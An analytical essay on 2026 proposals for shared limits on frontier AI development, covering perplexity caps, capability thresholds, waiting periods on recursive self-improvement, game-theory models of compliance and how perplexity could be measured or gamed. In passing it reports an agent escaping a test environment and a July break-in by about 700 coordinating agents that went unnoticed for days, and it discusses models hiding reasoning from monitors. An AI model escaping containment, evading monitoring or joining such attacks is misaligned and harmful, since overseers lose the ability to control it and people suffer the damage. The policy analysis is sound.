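In September, OpenAI asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. In late November, Pachocki suggested a possible standard, under which no developer would cross common limits until people's understanding of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he proposed perplexity as the shared measure and published OpenAI's own scores.

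Alaga and Schuett would let developers continue until a test shows danger, whereas Pachocki would have them stop at an agreed point until they can show that they understand more. His approach protects better against dangers that nobody has thought to test for, but it depends heavily on the choice of milestone. Pachocki doubts that OpenAI can soon find a theory of generalisation without more powerful AI. If such a theory were the milestone, finding it might require AI that the limit forbids, and developers could then never move past the limit. A workable milestone would have to be more modest, such as correctly predicting how often a new model will disobey instructions in situations that were not in its training.

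On 30 November Altman and Brockman turned the idea into two principles. They believed people should remain in control of the future, and gave this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes. The first principle, as Downes quotes it, is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds.

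The first principle leaves a lot of room for interpretation. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the limits can increase as confidence in safety measures increases and "as human capabilities grow". AI tools already make people more capable, so if human capabilities include what people can do with AI, every advance in AI raises the limit. If they include only what people can do unaided, their growth will hardly raise it. Downes's complaint that the proposal amounts to no limits at all is fair under the first reading, at least until someone specifies a number.

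The second principle would be easier to turn into a rule. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They recommend measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". But a model that learned to do more of its reasoning without writing it out would be harder to monitor even if its perplexity stayed the same. So the rule would need one measurement to track the model's capability and another, of how well people can monitor it, to decide whether its developer may go further.

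Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs follow the rules, or what would happen to a lab that broke them. They leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They are more specific about why they want shared rules. They write that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". If every developer had the same duty, a cautious one would fall less far behind by pausing.

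### Amodei's outline for a law

Amodei published his second essay on the same day. In June he had asked for mandatory testing for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated research risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November proposal is much broader, though he calls it an early outline. It would bind only companies at or near the frontier.

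It has five principles, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, sets out one by one:

1. A developer would assess the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed third parties would test models, with the power to block internal training as well as releases.
3. Embedded evaluators would work inside each company.
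4. A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. This is the speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
5. Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not improved to match.

The fifth principle is close to what Altman and Brockman want. The main difference is that Amodei addresses legislators, so his version includes testers who can refuse approval. His first and second principles also apply earlier than most existing rules, because a company that never released its strongest model would still have to assess it and let outsiders test it.

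The speed limit is the newest of the proposed rules. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's promise not to use the new model during those 14 days for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work can continue.

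Two parts of Anthropic's promise would be hard to apply in a rule for all developers. The promise covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", so somebody has to decide which models do. It also forbids research according to its aim, but the same research can have several aims. For instance, a better automatic grader makes a model safer because the model can no longer score well by cheating, and more capable because it has to learn the real task. An inspector would struggle to decide whether a company had built the grader for safety or for capability.

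How much the wait would slow things down depends on how long it takes to build a model. Suppose that a company needs 120 days for each new generation, and that AI later cuts this to 10 days. Both figures are invented. The number of generations a year would then be:

| Wait after each model | 120 days to build | 10 days to build |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 36.5 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 15.2 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 5.2 |
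| 90 days | 1.7 | 3.7 |

At around today's speed, the 14-day wait would barely matter. If self-improvement took off, the same wait would cut the number of model generations by more than half, and a 90-day wait would keep the pace close to the present one. The rule is therefore fairly well targeted, since it slows companies little unless the rapid self-improvement they fear happens. But the table's figures depend on a company doing no work on its next model during the wait. In practice, its staff and older models could keep working, so the real delay would be shorter. A company might also get round a legally required wait by building a series of slightly better models, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last.

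Häggström finds the 14 days that Anthropic promised almost absurdly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first plan to slowing down to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been a better figure, and that the driver needs to stop the car. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that once self-improvement took off, it would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, as under the proposed law, would add about 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström's arithmetic is therefore a strong argument against Anthropic's promise but a much weaker one against the proposed law. His fog metaphor applies to both, because we can't see how close the danger is and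 so don't know whether even 18 months would be enough.

Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law, and he wants states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. Mowshowitz criticises much of Amodei's essay but strongly agrees with both points. Any such law would be difficult to pass. Duball reported that at the end of September, Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse.

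### Simple rules and what they miss

Some of these rules would fit in a sentence, such as "do not train a model to a perplexity below this figure" or "do not use a new model for AI research before this date". Companies that train their models differently and disagree about alignment can still agree on a number or a date. Such rules are also easier to check than a requirement for "sufficient" safeguards, because anyone with access to the right records can compare a score with a limit, while two competent experts may disagree about what is sufficient.

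Clear rules are also more likely to last. A mistaken accusation can end a conditional pause as surely as a real violation, and companies are less likely to misjudge whether another company has exceeded a numerical limit than whether its safety work is good enough.

Limits of this kind were a popular idea at The Curve, a conference of AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders held in Berkeley in early October. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reports that several speakers said it might be necessary to limit how intelligent future systems become. They gave few details, and Newton observes that a lot depends on how one defines and assesses intelligence. He mentions cruder limits that would avoid this problem, such as limits on a system's computing power or on how many copies of itself it can run.

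Newton also points out that any such limit would need means of enforcement that do not exist yet. He writes that no single lab or country could impose one, and that the US government actively opposes them. A simple rule makes a breach easier to recognise, but somebody still has to act on it.

Simple rules can fail to address the cause of the harm. A strict enough limit based on perplexity might have kept OpenAI from building the models behind the July break-in. But a limit that allowed those models would have had no effect on the impossible tasks, the software store through which the agents found each other, or the failure to notice them for days. A limit on the number of copies would have come closer to addressing the cause, since about 700 agents joined the attack, but that is easy to see afterwards. People tend to choose simple limits in response to the last accident, and the next one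 may have a different cause.

Companies would also have a strong incentive to improve whatever the rule left out. If a rule limited only perplexity, they could stop improving that score and put more effort into reinforcement learning. A longer rule, with many kinds of tests and inspectors who can use their judgement, would make this harder. But it would also lead to more arguments about what the rule means, and more chances for a company to win them by being stubborn.

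The length of a document is a poor guide to how easy it would be to check compliance. The White House accord fits on two pages because the companies put off the difficult part, deciding how good the controls have to be. Alaga and Schuett's proposal is much longer but still leaves the crucial threshold open.

A simple numerical threshold is most useful for deciding when an examination must start. People with proper access can then decide whether the developer may continue. Altman and Brockman's second principle and Amodei's fifth could both work this way. Much of the argument would then be about the examination itself, but nobody could delay it by disputing whether it was due. A waiting period requires no judgement about safety, so there is less to dispute, but it guarantees only a delay. A company could comply fully while spending all 90 days using older models to prepare its next training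 run.

### Which risks each proposal would reach

The two documents that companies have signed, the accord and the Paris Call, deal mainly with accidents and misuse. A developer can prevent many accidents by itself, so most of the commitments in them are things companies could already do without an agreement. Shared rules could help most with limiting haste, but no group of companies has yet signed anything that does this. Pachocki, Altman and Brockman, and Amodei have all proposed such limits, but so far only Amodei's waiting period includes a number.

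Theft gets less attention, though Alaga and Schuett would have developers guard a dangerous model more closely, and Amodei's fifth principle requires security to improve along with capability. Only Amodei's third step is meant to bring in Chinese developers, and it is the vaguest part of his plan.

| Proposal | What triggers a duty | Required action | Who checks | Penalty | Still open | Avoidable risks it reaches |
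|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | All developers pause work on it and on similar models until safeguards are in place | Developers, an auditor or a regulator, depending on the version | From public pressure to fines | What counts as failing, and as similar | Misuse, accidents, theft, and haste once a test has failed |
| Amodei's three steps (September 2026) | None for the inspectors, who are always present | Admit embedded evaluators, then agree on standards and limits | Embedded evaluators | None unless governments add one | The limits themselves | Accidents at first, haste if the second step succeeds |
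| White House accord (September 2026) | None; the duties are continuous | Four layers of controls and audits | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | None | How good the controls must be | Accidents and some misuse |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | A serious incident, for the alerts | Share alerts; allow outside testing "where appropriate" | Outside testers, where companies use them | None | When testing is appropriate | Accidents and some misuse |
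| Pachocki's common limits (November 2026) | A model reaches the agreed limit | Go no further until understanding reaches a milestone | Not settled | Not settled | The limit and the milestone | Haste |
| Altman and Brockman's two principles (November 2026) | A model reaches a capability threshold | Demonstrate sufficient safeguards | Not settled | Not settled | Where the first limit lies | Haste and some accidents |
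| Amodei's five principles (November 2026) | Training or internal use begins; a model is significantly more capable | Assess risks, accept tests and inspectors, and wait 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve the next | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Blocked training or release; liability for harm | Exact thresholds, and whether Congress will act | Accidents, misuse, theft and haste |

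## What models of competition predict about compliance

Until a government enforces one of these limits, a company will follow it only if it expects to do better by complying than by defecting. Game theory studies such choices, where each side's best move depends on what the other does. We can use it to identify which quantities matter, but not to estimate how much a real company would gain by cheating.

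### Two companies and one rule

Suppose two companies have agreed to limit how fast they develop AI. Each month, each company gets 4 points if both comply and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. The numbers are invented, and the points stand for anything the companies value, such as profit or influence.

A company gains 1 by defecting, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival complies, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival defects. So both defect and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both complied. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios referred to.

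So far the payoffs leave out the danger. Suppose that defecting brings a gain *g*, but also adds a probability *p* of a disaster that would cost the company *L*. The company defects if

*g* > *pL*, or equivalently *p* < *g*/*L*.

With *g* = 1 and *L* = 20, the break-even point is an added risk of 5%. At 3%, the expected loss is 0.6, so the company does better to defect. At 8%, the expected loss is 1.6, so it does better to comply, even if nobody is watching.

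*L* includes only the company's own loss. If the whole world's loss from the same disaster were 2,000, the expected harm would exceed the company's gain at any added risk above 0.05%. A selfish company would therefore accept added risks between 0.05% and 5%, even though they are bad for the world.

The added risk may also depend on what the rival is doing. Say the first company to defect adds 8%, and the second adds only 3% because much of the danger is already there. After subtracting the expected losses, a company's payoffs are:

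| | Rival complies | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Company defects | 3.4 | −0.2 |

Now each company does best by making the same choice as the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Joint compliance and joint defection are both stable. The companies will comply without the threat of punishment if each is confident enough that the other will too.

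The heads of the companies talk as if they were in a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at Davos in January, when Hassabis was asked if he would support a pause that every competitor joined and said, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". These statements are weak evidence about the companies' incentives, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to expect it to comply.

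Companies' incentives to comply may well differ from rule to rule. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory tests for AI models, models races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If that is right, companies should find it easier to keep a rule about testing than a limit on the speed of development. A company that breaks the limit can take its rivals' customers, while one that skips a test may save only a few weeks.

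Some companies may also see no benefit in a shared safety rule. In the race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn only 1, so they gain nothing from an agreement to be safe before the risk of ruin is counted. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, while two players who are always unsafe expect 68 × (1 − *p*) each, where *p* is the chance that a player loses everything by playing unsafe. Joint safety is better only if *p* is above about 13%. A company that thinks disaster is less likely than that would have no reason to want the rule.

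### Repetition and slow detection

Real companies compete month after month, so they can respond to a breach. In the simplest strategy, called a grim trigger, a company complies until it discovers that its rival has defected, then defects forever.

How well this works depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much next month's payoff is worth today. Go back to the payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 1, with no disaster. A company that always complies gets

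4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4/(1 − δ).

A company that defects and goes undetected for *k* months gets 5 in each of those months and 2 in every month afterwards. That is worth

5(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + 2δᵏ/(1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good if 4 ≥ 5(1 − δᵏ) + 2δᵏ. The right-hand side simplifies to 5 − 3δᵏ, so the condition is

δᵏ ≥ 1/3.

The one-third threshold comes from comparing both companies with a cheat who is never caught and gets 5 a month forever. A company that complies gets 1 less each month from the start. A company that cheats and is caught gets 3 less each month, but only after *k* months. Complying is at least as good as cheating if losing 3 after *k* months is as bad as losing at least 1 today.

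The monthly discount factor therefore has to be at least 0.33 if rivals discover a breach after one month, 0.69 if it takes three months, and 0.83 if it takes six. A business with ordinary patience easily meets these conditions. A company that discounts the future by 1% a month has a discount factor of 0.99, and would keep the rule even if it could cheat undetected for nine years.

But δ also has to account for the chance that the contest will end soon. If the contest has a 20% chance of ending each month, δ is at most 0.8. The rule then survives if a breach takes four months to discover, but not if it takes five.

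A grim trigger is also harsher than it needs to be, which matters if companies sometimes accuse each other by mistake. If δ is 0.9 and a breach takes three months to discover, two months of joint defection are just enough to make cheating unprofitable. The companies could then return to complying, so a false alarm would suspend the agreement for two months instead of ending it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a more realistic version. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance their AI, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster can happen only when the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety research, and it becomes more likely as the gap grows. A firm that paces keeps its AI level with safety research.

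If racing is not very dangerous, no pacing agreement lasts, however quickly the firms discover a breach. If racing is moderately dangerous, pacing can last as long as breaches are discovered within some time limit. If racing is dangerous enough, pacing can last however long discovery takes, because a firm would do worse by racing even if its rival never noticed. The threat to resume racing matters only in the middle case, where it is believable because each firm would race if its rival did.

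Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by revealing a firm's internal progress before it releases a model. The small number of frontier developers also helps. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) notes that violations are easier to see in a small group, but that the companies still have to pay to set up and verify each deal.

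### A lead that rivals cannot punish

These predictions assume that rivals can still punish a defector once they find out. Recursive self-improvement could make that false, because a company with a secret head start might be too far ahead to catch by the time its rivals discover the breach.

Let *q* be the probability that the lead has become decisive by then, so that the defector goes on getting 5 for ever instead of falling to 2. The condition for compliance becomes

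(1 − *q*)δᵏ ≥ 1/3.

If a decisive lead is certain, the left-hand side is zero and a company will defect however patient it is. Even a company that valued the future as much as the present would defect if *q* were above two-thirds.

A decisive lead would probably be worth much more than 5. If it were worth 20 a month, a very patient company would defect whenever *q* was above one in nine. Patience supports the rule in the ordinary repeated game, but here it can undermine the rule, because the more patient a company is, the more it values a permanent lead.

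A six-month delay in discovering a breach might do little harm today, but it could end the agreement once research moves as fast as Christiano expects it to under full automation. Waiting periods like the one Amodei proposes would slow the growth of a lead and give rivals more time to notice it, but only if a company cheating on other rules still observed the waiting period.

A company that did not fear its rivals would still fear disaster. But the prize also grows, which makes the company willing to accept more risk. If the prize, *g*, rises from 1 to 10 while the loss from disaster, *L*, stays at 20, the break-even risk rises from 5% to 50%.

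*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that racing for a decisive advantage is the only rational strategy, even when everyone shares the risk of catastrophe. In its model, verification slows the race during development but makes the final "breakout" stage less stable. This follows from the assumption that the winner gets nearly everything. The one remedy the paper identifies is well-designed liability, which could deter a leader from deploying an unsafe system.

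### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an influential older model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI, with no agreement between them. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

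The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. A large µ means skill counts for more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

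Suppose that one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at total safety if that figure is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With µ and *e* both at 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams brings it down to zero.

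The results change when the teams know more. If each knows only its own capability, strong teams take care and weak ones gamble. If everyone knows everything, the most capable team wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A team that is far ahead can afford to be careful, but a team that is barely ahead can't. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

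| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always increases the risk. Adding teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner of a crowded race is then less likely to be a weak team that took big risks.

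### Does this count against publishing progress?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they know nothing about one another's capabilities. Taken at face value, this suggests that publishing perplexity scores, as OpenAI has done, is a mistake.

But companies know roughly how good their own models are, so total ignorance isn't an option, and the useful comparison is between the last two columns of the table. The effect of publishing is smaller there, and it can raise or lower the risk. In the last row, where the teams are less hostile and cutting corners matters more than skill, sharing the information lowers the risk from 78% to 67%.

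More importantly, the teams in this model have no shared rule to follow. They choose their level of safety only once, so they can respond to news about a rival only by racing harder. In a repeated game, companies use the same news to detect breaches. A published score helps most when companies can compare it with an agreed limit, and it could do real harm in a close race if there is no such limit.

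*Racing to Ruin* gives another reason for caution. In its model, a firm that stops developing can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. Each firm also suspects that the other might be the kind that never stops. If news of a stop arrives faster, stopping first is safer, because a sensible rival will soon follow. But a firm also loses less by continuing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops.

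In one worked example, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that the other would ever stop. If the model's unit of time is a year, the two can agree to stop together if news takes more than about 28 months to arrive. They cannot if it takes 7 to 28 months, and below 7 months stopping first becomes worthwhile. The 7-to-28-month gap disappears once each firm sees more than about a 12% chance that the other is willing to stop, so the problem arises only between firms that deeply distrust each other.

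Companies could also let rivals know about breaches without showing them how close the race is. An inspector might report only whether a company has stayed within the limit, much as the auditor in *Coordinated Pausing* would report a failed test. Rivals would learn enough to respond but little that would help them race.

### Why recent models disagree

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is much more pessimistic about voluntary limits than *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Gan models three labs as they progress from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The first to reach the end of this period has the best chance of a commercial prize, but a disaster at any lab ruins all three.

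In the model, racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would nearly halt that research, cutting its share of computing power to 0.06%. The period would then last 69 months, and the risk would fall to 6%. If the rule could delay the labs by no more than 12 months, the risk would fall only to 47%.

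Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month's delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab accepts the delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least 8.3 points. Of those 8.3 points, 0.25 comes from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

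If only one lab kept the pledge, its rivals would slow down from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves. The number of labs also matters, as it did for Armstrong and colleagues. The risk is 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four.

The two papers disagree largely because they make different assumptions about what companies can do. In Gan's model, labs choose a speed once and stick to it, so rivals never respond when a lab breaks the pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other and react. Gan's result is therefore a good guide to a pledge that nobody monitors, but a poor one to a rule with inspectors and rivals who are ready to speed up again.

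In Gan's model, the White House accord, which has auditors but no limit on speed, does little to slow the race. If its audits led every lab to raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, because the labs would offset part of the extra safety by racing harder. With the same safety spending and a common limit on research, the risk would be 4%.

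Gan also finds that the race would slow to the coordinated pace if every lab published all its capability findings at once, because no lab could then get ahead. Labs would have to give away their methods, which goes much further than publishing a score. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, would get those methods too, and any delay in publishing would bring back part of the race.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that pace can develop AI as fast as safety research advances without any risk, so they give up less by not racing when that research is faster. In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as a rival's progress lowers them. If safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development, pacing becomes possible once the danger from racing reaches 0.5 on the model's scale. If it moves at nine-tenths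 of the top speed, a danger of 0.1 is enough.

Pacing is also harder when one company is ahead. In the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the leader holds back while the other firm races to catch up, and then the two continue side by side. The leader's investors would probably dislike this. In their model, the leader never waits if safety research is far enough behind.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem between two states. Each either pauses or races towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause out of self-interest if both think a catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the value of winning, and both race if neither thinks so. For a range of views in between, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so.

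There is also a range where the leader pauses out of fear and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. If companies behave in the same way, the company that is behind is the most likely to break a rule. A rule that only the most worried companies wanted would be especially vulnerable to such violations.

### What the models cannot show

None of these models can show how dangerous the race is, because their most important numbers are assumptions. Gan took the 75% risk and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. If the risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

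Companies don't know how large the danger is either, and this uncertainty may weaken a rule. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments based on climate change, in which players pay into a common fund to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When players are unsure where the threshold is, cooperation collapses, even among those who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. In the simple game above, a company that estimates the added risk at 3% defects, while one that estimates it at 8% complies, and at present nobody could prove either estimate wrong.

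The models also treat each company as a single decision-maker that knows exactly what counts as defecting. In a real company, employees may report a breach, which would let rivals find out sooner, and lawyers may argue that there was no breach.

Where both racing and pacing are stable, the theory doesn't predict which will happen, and the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes a definition of the race to the bottom by Amanda Askell and colleagues, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but "each agent believes it is in their interest to defect". That belief is correct in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt it is correct only if the others are about to defect. A company in a stag hunt with good reason to trust its rivals would therefore have no reason to cheat.

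## Whether compliance can be measured and checked

Companies need evidence of what a rival is doing to have good reason to trust it. A rule that limits capability requires a measurement that means the same thing at every company, and someone with enough access to notice when a company has fudged it. Since July, OpenAI and Anthropic have let outside investigators examine some of their work, and both have published internal measurements. Their experience shows fairly well how such checks could fail.

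### What perplexity measures

A language model reads text as tokens, short pieces such as a word or part of a word. At each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose that a test text has *n* tokens, and that the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that really came at position *i*. Its log-perplexity is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*,

and its perplexity is *e*ᴸ. If a model gives the four tokens of a very short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.9, its log-perplexity is 0.60 and its perplexity is 1.8. A model that was certain of every token, and right, would have a log-perplexity of zero.

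A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a computer can store predictable text in fewer bits. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of data. Pachocki therefore wants companies to compare their progress using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He admits that publishing OpenAI's scores gives competitors a clearer view of the company's progress.

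overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last two columns below follow from the log-perplexity, and the final one is a geometric average.

| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Models that began to solve open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
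| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

Small steps in the score add up over a long text. A model that scores 0.70 gives a 1,000-token text a probability about 10²⁶ times as high as a model that scores 0.76 does. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that as scores fell, models first became fluent in conversation, then reached expert level in cybersecurity, and most recently produced the results in mathematics.

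Nobody knew beforehand which ability would appear at which score, as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki also says he does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where the danger starts. It could still be useful, as a speed limit is, but a company that stayed above it could not claim to have shown that its model was safe.

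The series also has an odd shape, hardly moving between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, then dropping steeply in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that this is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI admits that it has only a small amount of test text, and it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that this explains the shape, and reads the flat stretch as a period when OpenAI's progress came almost entirely after pretraining. If so, a limit on perplexity would have missed most of what improved the models in those years.

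Perplexity can also favour a model that is usually wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a version of this for a class of Transformer models, and invented numbers can illustrate the problem. Suppose one model always gives the right token a probability of 0.45 and a wrong one 0.55. Its first choice is always wrong, and its log-perplexity is 0.80. Another model gives the right token 0.95 nine times out of ten but only 0.0001 the tenth time. Its first choice is right 90% of the time, yet its log-perplexity is worse, at 0.97, because the formula penalises confident mistakes heavily. The paper concludes that a more confident model will get the better score only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. Large differences in perplexity between models from the same company probably reflect real progress, but small ones are a weak basis for accusing anyone of breaking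 a rule.

### Comparing one company with another

The formula divides total loss by the number of tokens, and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict the same text equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one company's system splits the text into 250 tokens and the other's into 320, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.625. A shared rule against losses below 0.70 per token would then put the second company in breach but not the first.

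Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was not hard.

Measuring loss per character corrects for differences in how companies split up text. If the text in the example has 1,000 characters, both models have a loss of 0.20 per character. But the correction works only if both companies score the same text, and at present they don't. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tested its models on its own internal code since GPT-3.5, keeping that code out of the training data. Anthropic also tests on its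 own code. One company's code may be more repetitive than the other's, and dividing by characters doesn't correct for that.

Outsiders can still compare how fast each company's curve falls, though even this comparison could mislead. Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic merges. If a company added code written by its own model to its test, its next model might score better just because a similar model wrote the code. An old, fixed test text would avoid this problem.

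In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a reasonable third party could quite easily make a shared test for all the frontier companies. Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023) helped to create a similar test, Paloma, which scores models on 546 domains of English text and code, since a model that predicts one kind of text well may do worse on another. A shared limit would need a similar mixture, and somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each kind of text, such as biology papers. A company whose models were weak in biology would want biology papers to have a high weight.

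The test would have to stay secret because a company that knew its contents could leave similar material out of its training, getting a worse score to stay within a limit on perplexity. Benchmark makers normally hide their questions to stop companies from training on the answers and getting better scores. The tester would also have to use the raw pretrained model, before reinforcement learning. Companies do not usually release that version, so an outsider would need access to their systems.

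### Kaplan's reply for Anthropic

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in return, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised OpenAI for sharing its data and called loss an excellent research tool, but he found three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

The most important is that loss misses what happens in reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests of finished models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, gives these figures:

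| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the capability index. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had nearly the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

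Kaplan also thinks a company could easily cheat by making its loss look worse without making the finished model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity is infinite.

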